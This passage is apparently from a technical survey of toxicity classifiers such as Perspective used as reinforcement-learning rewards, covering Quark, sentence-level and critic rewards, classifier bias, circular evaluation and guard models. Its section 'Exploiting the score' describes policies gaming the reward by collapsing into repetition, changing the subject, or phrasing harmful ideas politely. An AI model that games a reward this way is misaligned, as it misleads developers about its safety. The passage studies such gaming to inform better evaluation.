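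The two models trained on the reward had far lower toxicity scores than the other methods, and their text remained much more predictable. The improvement carried over to prompts for short stories, which neither model had seen in training, where the average maximum toxicity was 0.572 for GPT-2, 0.234 for PPO and 0.193 for Quark. Quark's lead over PPO is less certain because Lu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves and did not repeat the runs often enough to estimate how much the results vary by chance.

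The size of the drop from 0.527 is uncertain too. Lu and colleagues scored PPO and Quark between January and May 2022 but copied GPT-2's figures from an earlier paper, and Google changes Perspective's models over time. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists the same PPO and Quark results beside a score of 0.385 for GPT-2 Large. Measured from 0.385, PPO's reduction would be 0.167 instead of 0.309. The newer baseline also has a perplexity of 25.57, so the text generation method probably changed as well as the classifier.

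Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores, so the table shows that the policies learned to get good scores from the classifier on new prompts. Lu and colleagues ran a separate human evaluation to find out whether people agreed with its scores.

Further experiments on validation prompts suggest which parts of the Quark algorithm matter. Full Quark had a toxicity score of 0.194. Removing the reward tokens and training only on the best fifth of the pool, which amounts to repeated rejection sampling, gave a score of 0.263. The model evidently benefits from seeing bad continuations labelled as bad. Keeping the tokens but still training only on the best fifth lowered the score to 0.115, but the measure of distinct word pairs also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43. This model had the best toxicity score of all because the score does not penalize repetition.

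Removing the KL penalty from Quark changed the results only slightly. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.194 to 0.192, and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. Quark trains on samples from a model that starts as GPT-2, which may already keep the trained model fairly close to the original.

Unlike the mathematics tools in the earlier experiments, Perspective runs only on Google's servers. If each of the 16 rounds covered all 85,000 prompts, training required about 1.4 million queries, and each full test of a model required another 250,000. Lu and colleagues thank the Perspective team for supporting their requests for a higher quota.

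### Scoring after every sentence

A single reward for the whole output does not show which part was toxic. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, queried Perspective after every sentence instead. If the output consists of sentences $y_1,\dots,y_L$, the reward for sentence $j$ is the score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it:

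$$r_j=s(y_1\dots y_{j-1})-s(y_1\dots y_j).$$

A sentence that makes the text more toxic gets a negative reward, and one that makes it less toxic gets a positive reward. The following scores are invented for illustration, and the empty text has a score of 0.

| Sentence | Score of the text so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| We waited an hour for a table. | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| The waiter was a complete idiot. | 0.72 | −0.70 |
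| The soup was good, though. | 0.60 | +0.12 |

The rewards add up to −0.60. Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel and leave the score of the empty text minus the score of the complete text. The reward for the whole text would be $1-0.60=0.40$, which differs from the sum only by the constant 1, so both methods rank any two complete outputs in the same order. The cancellation also means that a policy can't increase its total reward by adding bland sentences, as it could if the code scored each sentence separately and added up the results.

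With one reward at the end, every token in the example leads to the same 0.40. With sentence rewards, the tokens in the third sentence lead only to the +0.12 that follows them, so training no longer penalizes the text about the soup for the insult. The tokens in the second sentence lead to −0.58. The first sentence still precedes the whole loss, but PPO's advantage estimates usually give less weight to later rewards.

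PPO's value function could in principle also attribute the low reward to the right sentence. A perfect value function would predict a low final reward as soon as the insult appeared, so the third sentence would not be penalized. Sentence rewards help because a real value function has to learn these predictions from noisy examples.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, limited outputs to 48 tokens and averaged three runs. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.192 for GPT-2 to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward. Perplexity was 11.75 with the whole-text reward and 9.77 with the sentence reward, close to GPT-2's 9.58. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence reward. Since the two rewards favour the same outputs, longer training might have narrowed the gap in toxicity. The sentence reward requires another classifier query for each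 extra sentence.

The scores of 0.130 for plain PPO and 0.196 for Quark are not directly comparable, so they don't show that PPO had overtaken Quark. Wu and colleagues took the maximum over four samples and Lu and colleagues over 25, and a maximum over more samples is higher on average even if the model is the same. The output lengths and query dates also differed. Together these differences had a large effect, since GPT-2 before training scored 0.192 in Wu and colleagues' experiment and 0.527 in Lu and colleagues'. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise notes on its *RealToxicityPrompts* page that its results with five samples are not directly comparable with the original ones.

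### Rewards from a critic

In *Quark*'s setting, continuations are often a single sentence, so scoring after every sentence adds little. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, looked for the toxic words themselves. They gave each output to a second language model, the critic, with a description of toxic language and three worked examples. The critic marked the toxic passages, and the code attached a penalty to the tokens inside them. PPO then trained the policy on

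$$r=(1-s)+0.5\,r_{\text{critic}},$$

where the Perspective term still arrived at the last token and the critic's term arrived wherever it had marked something.

With GPT-3.5 as critic and GPT-2 Large as policy, average maximum toxicity was 0.133 and the toxicity probability was 0.7%, compared with 0.218 and 4.4% for PPO. Cao and colleagues copied the PPO figures from *Quark*, so those figures and their own come from different versions of Perspective. In Wu and colleagues' set-up with four samples, the toxicity score was 0.050, compared with 0.081 for sentence rewards.

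Their experiment with Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 offers a fairer comparison, because they trained both versions. PPO alone reached 0.276, with a toxicity probability of 12.53%. When Llama 2 also acted as its own critic, these fell to 0.176 and 3.68%. Only instructing Llama 2 to avoid toxic language, with three examples in the prompt, gave 0.426 and 32.5%. The critic requires more computation, but the policy trained with it also did better when both methods used the same amount.

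Cao and colleagues attribute the gain to better placement of credit. To test this, they gave the critic's penalties to random tokens at about the same rate and found no improvement over PPO. This shows that not just any additional reward would have helped. But the random penalties indicated neither whether the critic had found toxic words nor where they were, so the test doesn't show which information mattered. The critic's rewards don't cancel as Wu and colleagues' do, so an output with many marked words loses more reward than it would under Perspective's score alone. This heavier penalty may partly explain the improvement. Training on the critic's rewards alone also beat training on Perspective's, even though Perspective measured the results.

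### Toxicity rewards in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used older models, GPT-2 Large (2019) and Llama 2 (2023), and the task was to add a few dozen tokens to a sentence fragment. They show how the reward works, but they are weak evidence of how it would affect a current model that writes long answers to instructions.

Since then, researchers seem to have largely stopped using Perspective as a direct reward. The closest recent use is in *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), which improves a released model by placing 50 trained vectors in front of its input. The vectors first learn to make the model imitate a safer one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains them on fixed pairs of outputs, making the preferred output in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The safer model writes the preferred output and the original model writes the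 rejected one.

A pair is kept only if its two Perspective scores differ by more than a set margin and the preferred output scores below a threshold. The threshold keeps the model from learning to prefer a toxic output just because the other is worse. Perspective therefore acts as a filter and never scores new outputs while the vectors are changing, which limits the policy's opportunities to exploit flaws in the classifier. Perspective also scores the finished models, and *DAPI* (2025), which reduces toxicity by altering GPT-2 Large's internal activity, uses it only for this evaluation.

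For reinforcement learning, researchers now use classifiers that they can download. *RL-IF* (2026) uses PPO to train the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, with the output of an open hate-speech classifier as the reward. Training takes 300 rounds of 64 outputs each, about 19,200 in all, and no outside service is needed to score them. Perspective still influences the training indirectly, because the prompts are those from RealToxicityPrompts with a stored Perspective toxicity score above 0.3. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) uses the same reward classifier and largely follows an example from TRL, a widely used training library.

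Both papers measure the results with a different classifier from the one that supplies the reward. This improves on the earlier experiments, since a policy that only exploits one classifier's errors may not score well on another. However, the check is weakened because the second classifier comes from DaNLP, a set of tools for Danish, while the prompts are in English.

*Text Detoxification* (2025) applies GRPO to a different task, rewriting toxic sentences in acceptable language. Its reward combines a classifier's output with a measure of how much of the original meaning the rewrite keeps. Without the measure of meaning, the policy could get full reward by replacing every toxic sentence with the same polite one.

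## Does a lower toxicity score mean less harmful text?

A lower toxicity score means less harmful text up to a point. People find text from models with low toxicity scores less offensive than text from untreated models, but human ratings improve much less than the scores do. Models can also lower their scores by avoiding harmless subjects and dialects that the classifier wrongly rates as toxic.

Lu and colleagues checked Quark's scores by having human raters compare a text from Quark with one from another model and judge which was less rude or disrespectful. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of comparisons Quark won, and the second is the share the other model won. The rest were ties. The web prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, on which Quark's toxicity probability was 3.5%.

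| Compared with | Its toxicity probability (web prompts) | Less toxic, web prompts | Less toxic, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 21% – 7% | 18% – 6% |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 12% – 12% | 16% – 10% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 14% – 10% | 16% – 7% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 12% – 12% | 15% – 8% |

Raters judged Quark less toxic than GPT-2 three times as often as the reverse, so training on the score made a difference that people notice. The tie with PPO is unsurprising because the two models had similar scores. The tie with DAPT is harder to explain, since DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times Quark's. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other model, which is true for the story prompts but not for the web prompts.

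The measure may explain part of the discrepancy, because a prompt counts as toxic if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, DAPT's 36.0% would mean a chance of about 1.8% per continuation, and Quark's 3.5% a chance of about 0.14%. Most comparisons of single texts would then contain no toxic text. The scores could therefore be right despite the tie, since someone who reads one output at a time may barely notice a tenfold difference in toxicity probability.

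### When the same classifier trains and grades

Perspective supplied both Quark's reward and its test scores. To see why this is a problem, write the toxicity score of a text as

$$s=t+e,$$

where $t$ is the share of people who would call the text toxic and $e$ is the classifier's error. Training lowers the average of $s$. The policy can achieve this by writing less toxic text, which lowers $t$. It can also lower $e$, either by writing toxic text that the classifier underrates or by avoiding harmless text that it overrates. If the same classifier grades the result, all of these look like progress. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because the classifier makes the same kinds of error on them.

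Some of the later experiments graded with a second classifier, which helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Human ratings measure $t$ more directly, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found this circularity throughout the field. Researchers labelled data with Perspective's scores, trained models on the labels and then graded those models with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's errors could score well partly because of them. Of the papers reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter the models' training data.

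### What the score leaves out

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave their annotators the example prompt "Poor people don't deserve to live in". The continuation "nice houses" makes the full statement toxic, while "squalor" makes it harmless. If the training code sends only the continuation to the classifier, "nice houses" will not lower the reward.

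Hartmann and colleagues report that the service also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation omits. This hardly matters for continuations of 20 or 48 tokens, but in longer answers nothing after the cut-off would affect the policy's reward.

Jigsaw's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the annotators who labeled the classifier's training data could call a comment toxic if *either* condition held. The classifier therefore learned to flag a rude joke among friends even if nobody would leave because of it. Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxic comments drive people away at all, citing an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

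The number itself is easy to misread. Welbl and colleagues describe it as a calibrated probability, whereas Hartmann and colleagues call it uncalibrated. The two descriptions are less contradictory than they sound, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set of comments of which half were toxic. On such a set, a score of 0.8 can mean that a comment is four times as likely to be toxic as not. If only 5% of a model's outputs are toxic, the odds for an output with that score become

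$$4\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx0.21,$$

or a probability of about 17%. If only 0.5% are toxic, it falls to about 2%. This calculation assumes that toxic and harmless texts each keep the same spread of scores, which training on the score will disturb. But it shows why a high score is weaker evidence of toxicity when toxic text is rare.

The score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. An unmistakable mild insult can therefore score higher than an ambiguous threat, and a reward of one minus the score would then penalize the insult more.

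Hartmann and colleagues collect cases from other studies in which these weaknesses had measurable effects. In one, researchers compared Perspective with human coders of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, and its F1 was at most 0.33 at any threshold they tried. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a classifier with 33% precision and 33% recall would get the same result. Perspective was partly the wrong tool for this task, because incivility is not quite the same as toxicity. A developer who treats a toxicity score as a general measure of harm makes the same mistake.

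Perspective also systematically misses implicit hate speech, which readers need background knowledge to recognise. It wrongly flags counterspeech, in which people quote or answer abuse to oppose it, and slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.

Errors also differ between languages. An abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. If the reward were one minus the score, a policy would receive 0.90 for the Hindi insult and 0.03 for the English one.

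### Human ratings after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested how well the scores match human judgement once a model has become less toxic. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and reduced its toxicity in three ways, none of which used reinforcement learning:

- They removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 before training, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the collection.
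- They filtered the finished model's outputs by sampling up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a classifier rated as harmless. This was a separate classifier based on BERT, an older language model from Google, so that Perspective would not both filter and grade.
- They steered the model during generation with PPLM, a method that uses a small classifier to adjust the model's internal activity.

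On non-toxic prompts, the untreated model had a toxicity probability of 44%. The strictest data filter lowered it to 17%, and adding the output filter lowered it to 1%.

People then rated 300 continuations from each version, with at least three annotators per text. Because high scores had become rare, Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. On average, the methods lowered people's toxicity ratings as well as Perspective's scores.

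Annotators agreed with Perspective less often on the outputs that still scored high after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, annotators judged a smaller share toxic as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest methods, most were false alarms, and mentions of identity were especially common among these. With the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Combining all three methods left only three samples above 0.75, so the evidence for the strongest detoxification is limited.

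Once most of the outputs that still get high toxicity scores are harmless, training a model to lower its score further mainly suppresses harmless text. Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the score beyond this point would make the text less toxic to human readers.

Efforts to reduce bias in toxicity scores may also help less when the scores are low. According to Welbl and colleagues, thresholds of 0.7 to 0.9 are advisable for moderation, and Jigsaw focused on high scores when it tried to reduce bias. Welbl and colleagues used much lower thresholds to filter data, and a reward of one minus the score also depends on differences between low scores.

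Detoxification also reduced general ability. The strictest data filter lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use distant context, from 50.1% to 34.9%. But annotators' ratings of the text for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency stayed within 4% of the untreated model's.

### How a biased score becomes a biased policy

Toxicity classifiers learn some of their errors from the comments and labels in their training data. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two causes. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mislabel it as toxic. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in toxic examples. A classifier can then treat the dialect or the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

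Reinforcement learning can turn a classifier's scoring error into a change in what a model writes about. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs mention a minority and all outputs are equally harmless, but the classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.4 to outputs with the mention and 0.1 to the rest. If the reward is one minus the score and the KL penalty coefficient is $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy lowers the relative probability of an output with the mention by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, about 20. The share of outputs that mention the minority falls from 5% to about 0.26%.

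The KL penalty does little to stop a model from dropping minority subjects. In this example, the change adds about 0.004 to the penalty and raises the average reward by about 0.014. The penalty is small because dropping a rare subject barely changes the overall distribution. Quark's sorting can have a similar effect, because harmless outputs with inflated toxicity scores fall into lower quantiles.

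Xu and colleagues measured the bias with other methods of detoxification. They applied DAPT, PPLM, output filtering and GeDi (which steers generation with a second language model) to GPT-2 Medium, using labelled comments from Civil Comments. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting that kind of text. Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

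The disparity grew with the strength of detoxification under every technique. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high, though that setting is extreme and badly damages the model. Some of the overall rise in perplexity probably reflects the difference between news comments and tweets, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

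Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering training data. Their untreated model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with a loss per token of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering worsened predictions for both, but more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the untreated model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions of that text the most.

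Perspective could also mislead developers about the finished model. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores gave the filtered model a toxicity probability of 22% after African-American English and 14% after White-Aligned English. Human ratings of 100 continuations per setting showed no clear difference between the dialects, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors about as large. A developer who relied on Perspective's scores might detoxify the model further for African-American English.

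A small change in loss does not prove fairness. Suppose a filter lets through at least 1% of texts on some subject. The probability of such a text can then fall by a factor of up to 100, which adds up to $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to its total loss, or only 0.046 per token for a 100-token text. Welbl and colleagues prove the general version of this bound and warn that a model can almost stop writing about a group while its loss on text about that group hardly changes.

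None of these experiments trained a policy on a toxicity reward. The formula predicts that reinforcement learning would reproduce the bias, but the size of the effect would depend on $\beta$, how the policy explores and how often the original model mentions the subject. Lu and colleagues accept that Quark inherits Perspective's biases, but they did not measure them in the trained model.

### Exploiting the score

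A policy can lower its toxicity score without writing better text. The simplest way is to write text with almost no content, which is harmless but useless. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, saw this when they trained GPT-2 with PPO and removed the KL penalty. Four of the five sample outputs they print collapse into a repeated word, fragment or phrase. One continuation of a sentence about two Asian girls ends in a string of "cour cour cour".

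Five samples are too few to show how often this happened, and it doesn't happen with every algorithm. Quark needed no KL penalty to avoid it, although its output became repetitive when it was trained only on its best samples.

A model can also lower its toxicity score by changing the subject. Xu and colleagues gave their detoxified models the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English, then asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations tended to drift off topic, especially after the African-American English prompts. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi, one of the detoxified models, for topicality only half as often on those prompts as on the White-Aligned English ones. These models were steered or fine-tuned without a reward, so the results are evidence of what pressure from biased toxicity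 labels can do, but they don't measure reward hacking.

Quark's human evaluation provides some evidence against a general drift off topic. Its reward did not depend on the prompt, but raters found its continuations more topical than GPT-2's in 22% of pairs and less topical in 14%. They also rated its continuations more fluent in 26% of pairs and less fluent in 19%. The model may still have avoided particular subjects, which these averages would not show because Lu and colleagues did not break them down by dialect or by the group that a prompt mentioned.

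A policy might also express a harmful idea politely. Because Perspective fails to detect implicit hate speech, such text could earn a high reward. Lu and colleagues did not test whether training made it more common, and their human evaluation was poorly suited to finding it because the raters judged rudeness and disrespect. Polite instructions for hurting someone, for example, could pass both the classifier and the raters.

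### Less biased rewards and independent checks

Faal and colleagues tried to correct the reward itself with Reinforce-Detoxify, which replaces Perspective with a reward model built on BERT and trained on 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw. The model learns six tasks at once. Two concern toxicity and its subtypes, and the other four involve identifying mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. Learning to recognise identities separately is meant to make the model rely on them less when judging toxicity.

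With this reward, Faal and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and scored its output with Perspective. On non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity probability fell from 23.4% to 0.5%. The table shows the results for prompts taken from Wikipedia sentences about people from four groups, with 20 continuations per prompt.

| Prompts about | GPT-2 | DAPT | Reinforce-Detoxify |
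|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| African Americans | 44.7% | 24.8% | 1.8% |
| Asian Americans | 37.5% | 20.9% | 3.4% |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% |

The gap between European and African Americans disappeared, and the perplexity of the output did not rise for any of the four groups. But for prompts about religion, perplexity rose from 71 to 95.

These results address only part of the criticism. A policy that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned African Americans would also get low toxicity scores, and Faal and colleagues neither measured whether the text stayed on topic nor collected human ratings. They also did not train a second policy with an ordinary toxicity classifier as the reward, so it is unclear how much the extra tasks contributed. The classifier that learned all six tasks had an F1 of 0.89 for detecting toxicity, compared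 with 0.77 for the ordinary one, but that overall figure doesn't show whether false alarms became rarer for each group.

Using different classifiers for training and grading weakens the circularity. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) is another example. Troshin and colleagues used a reward model to guide generation without changing the language model's weights, then graded the output with Perspective and again with a classifier whose weights are public. The comparison between methods came out the same with both classifiers. This makes it less likely that the result depended on a quirk of Perspective, though both classifiers could still miss the same harmful text. Troshin and colleagues also warn that even a very low score doesn't necessarily mean a text is safe.

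Two classifiers trained on the same comments are less independent than they look. Faal and colleagues' reward model and Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, were both trained on data that Jigsaw published. If annotators mislabelled comments written in a particular dialect, both classifiers can repeat the error, and their agreement would be weak evidence of whether the text is harmful.

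Human raters can expose such shared errors if they also read outputs with low toxicity scores, because harmful text that the classifier missed will be among them. The outputs with the highest scores reveal only false alarms. Raters also need to know the dialect in question and see the prompt, or they may repeat the mistakes in the original labels.

The documented flaws don't show that Perspective was worse than other classifiers. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own tests for bias, and ran a public competition on the problem of identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues caution that this openness makes Perspective's failures unusually visible, and that closed competitors offer no comparable evidence. In one real-world test of hate speech detection, Perspective did very poorly but still outperformed the academic models. A developer who switched to a less-studied classifier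 might find fewer known biases only because it had been tested less.

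## What changes when a language model interprets the tool's output or replaces the tool?

In most of the experiments so far, a fixed rule turned a tool's output into a reward, such as one minus the toxicity score. A language model can instead interpret the output, or make the judgement without the tool. The model can consider context that a fixed rule ignores, but its errors also affect the result.

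### Feedback in words

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets language models revise their answers after seeing a tool's output. For a mathematics problem, the model writes a Python program, and software runs it. The model receives the error message or computed answer as text, criticises its program and writes a new one. This continues until the result stops changing, for at most four rounds.

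When ChatGPT rechecked its programs using the interpreter's output, its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 72.5% to 78.2%. It reached 77.0% without that output, so most of the gain came from rechecking the program. The tool mattered more for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which improved from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and dropped to 68.3% without it.

An interpreter shows what a program computes, but not whether the program answers the question. When Gou and colleagues used the reference answers to find the wrong programs and had ChatGPT revise only those, it scored 83.9%, 5.7 points higher than when it revised every program. This suggests that revision made some correct programs wrong.

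To reduce toxicity, the code sent each text to Perspective, picked the attribute with the highest score and turned it into a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The model then rewrote the text, up to four times, until its overall toxicity score fell below 10%. On 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, ChatGPT's toxicity probability fell from 19.2% to 4.0%.

Perspective's scores provided the feedback, determined when to stop and measured the final result. Any text that scored above 10% got another attempt, so a large improvement in those scores is unsurprising. When ChatGPT scored its own texts instead, toxicity probability rose to 22.3%. Gou and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. But ChatGPT may also have applied a different standard of toxicity from Perspective's, which was the only one used in the final measurement.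 *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) tested several models directly on distinguishing toxic sentences from harmless ones and judged the instruction-tuned models adequate.

None of this is training, so the model's next first draft is as likely to be toxic as the last one.

### Training on the feedback

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, used the tool to train a second model, the corrector, which rewrites the first model's outputs. The first model writes several outputs for each prompt, and the tool gives each a value $v$, arranged so that higher is better. The code then forms pairs of a worse output $y$ and a better one $y'$ for the same prompt, and samples them with probability proportional to

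$$\exp\big(\lambda_1\,[v(y')-v(y)]+\lambda_2\,s(y,y')\big),$$

where $s$ measures how similar the two texts are. The weight $\lambda_1$ favours large improvements, and $\lambda_2$ favours small edits. The corrector learns by ordinary next-word prediction to turn $y$ into $y'$. Its own rewrites then join the collection, so later pairs can contain better texts than the first model ever wrote.

Welleck and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as both generator and corrector, with values from Perspective, and toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. Quark's result was slightly higher at 3.5%, although they copied that figure from the earlier paper. For arithmetic, the value was 1 if a program printed the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A corrector with 1.3 billion parameters raised the GSM8K score from 8.57% to 21.26%.

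The corrector also works on models it was not trained with. A corrector trained on GPT-2's outputs lowered the toxicity of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 0.275 to 0.023. A developer can therefore use it with a model whose weights are not available. It needs Perspective only during training.

When Welleck and colleagues added written feedback to the score, telling the corrector which attribute to reduce (for instance, "decrease toxicity in profanity"), toxicity probability fell slightly further, from 2.6% to 2.0%. This version does need Perspective during use, to identify the worst attribute of each new text. On a set of arithmetic problems, written feedback raised accuracy from 74.31% to 81.76%, but the model that wrote it had seen the correct solution and could have revealed it. Welleck and colleagues therefore treat that result only as a test of whether a corrector can use such feedback.

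*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) makes a simpler change, called ALT. Quark sorts outputs by toxicity score into five groups and marks each group with a newly invented token. ALT replaces these tokens with the phrases "very toxic", "toxic", "medium toxic", "slightly toxic" and "nontoxic". After training, every prompt begins with "nontoxic".

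The phrases contain no more information from Perspective than Quark's tokens do, and both rate a text only relative to the others. Late in training, a text marked "toxic" may be quite harmless but score worse than most. The phrases probably have an advantage because GPT-2 has already seen the word "toxic" in many contexts, whereas it has to learn the meaning of an invented token from scratch.

Average maximum toxicity was 0.082 with ALT and 0.148 with Quark, at about the same perplexity. This comparison is sound because Abadal Lloret and colleagues re-evaluated Quark's model with the version of Perspective they used for their own. Their headline claim, a 62% reduction in toxicity compared with PPO, is weaker because PPO's score came from an earlier version of Perspective.

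In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote free-form feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. Training on this feedback did not improve on the starting model, and GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. It was more consistent when it labeled dialogue replies with one of four set phrases, such as "Harmless and very helpful", and training on those labels halved the number of replies classified as harmful. Longer feedback can carry more information, but this helps only if the model that writes it is consistent.

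### A reward model that calls tools

In the methods above, the developer decides which tool to run and how to use its output. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023) leaves both decisions to a reward model called Themis. In one of the paper's examples, Karlee has 100 grapes and 60 strawberries and gives each of two friends a fifth of each kind of fruit. The answer under review puts the remaining strawberries at 60 − 2 × 12 = 34 and the remaining fruit at 94, but the correct numbers are 36 and 96.

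1. **Thought.** Themis writes down whether it needs a tool. Here it decides to check the calculations.
2. **Tool call.** It names the calculator and copies out the six calculations in the answer.
3. **Observation.** Software runs the calculator and adds the result to the text: 60 − 2 × 12 does not equal 34.
4. **Rationale.** Themis writes a short assessment, which concludes that both the working and the final answer are wrong.
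5. **Score.** A final layer of the network turns the whole text into a single number, as in an ordinary reward model.

Unlike a rule-based verifier, this procedure needs no reference answer. But it gives a weaker guarantee, because the calculator checks only the arithmetic that Themis copies out, and Themis can catch a wrong setup only in its rationale.

Themis is a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. It could call seven tools: a calculator, a code interpreter, a translator, Google Search, Wikipedia search, a calendar and a weather service. Li and colleagues trained it on 13,604 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. It learned to score the better answer higher, using the same comparison formula as other reward models. It also learned to imitate examples of tool use, in which GPT-4 had written the thoughts, tool calls and rationales.

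The table shows how often Themis and an ordinary reward model built on Vicuna picked the better answer on test questions, after each was trained on the combined data from all the tools.

| Questions for | Ordinary reward model | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Code interpreter | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Wikipedia search | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google Search | 72.4% | 64.9% |
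| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Calendar and weather together | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| All questions | 75.6% | 93.3% |

Li and colleagues emphasise the overall gain of 17.7 points, about two thirds of which came from the 300 translation questions, where the ordinary model did worse than guessing. The weather scores were perfect because the weather service had also supplied the correct answers. For arithmetic, the gain was six of 154 questions, and it shrank to one question when Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each tool. On the Google Search questions, Themis did worse than the ordinary model after training on all the tools' data, but better when each model trained only on those questions (76.1% compared with 65.1%). Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the varied sources of the search data, which overlap with other subjects in the collection.

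Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis uses the tools' output. In one case they changed the weather service's report from "Sunny" to "Raining", which made the answer "Sunny" wrong. Themis's accuracy was only slightly lower on questions altered this way, so it was using the output. A faulty tool would therefore make it reward a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues then trained a Vicuna policy with PPO on each reward model's scores. On 200 prompts, people preferred the policy trained with Themis in all four areas tested, with a reported average advantage of 32%. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary, and the training prompts came from the same collection as the reward model's data.

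### Classifiers that read the rules

For harmful text, developers now often use a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Early guard models learned one fixed list of forbidden categories, which is a problem because people disagree about what is unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", and shows that its measured performance depends on how the test data's labelers defined unsafe. On prompts from a collection called Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 90.9 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 75.3 when they counted as safe. On another collection, ToxicChat, the corresponding scores were 66.2 and 80.9.

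The alternative is to give the classifier the definition along with the text. *LPG* (2026) describes guard models that process a set of plain-language rules for each judgement, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. A forum for adults could permit swearing between friends and still forbid insults, a distinction that Perspective's toxicity score doesn't make. This takes longer because the model has to process a potentially long document and determine which clauses apply.

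A classifier might learn to ignore the rules it is given and rely on what usually counts as harmful. To address this, *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for rules written by its users, is trained on the same conversation under two versions of the rules. The versions differ in a permission, threshold or exception, and the correct verdict changes to match. A model that ignored the rules would give the same verdict both times and get one wrong.

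*AdaGuard* (2026) presents a separate guard model of the same name, which has 4 billion parameters and learned through GRPO when to reason before answering. One version reasoned for about 76% of the rule sets at its peak and later settled near 43%. On rules supplied at the time of use, the model had an F1 of 88.2, higher than every other dedicated guard model in the comparison, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Gemma-4-26B, a far larger general-purpose model with no special training for this task, reached 88.8. Reading instructions carefully may therefore matter as much here as knowledge of harmful text.

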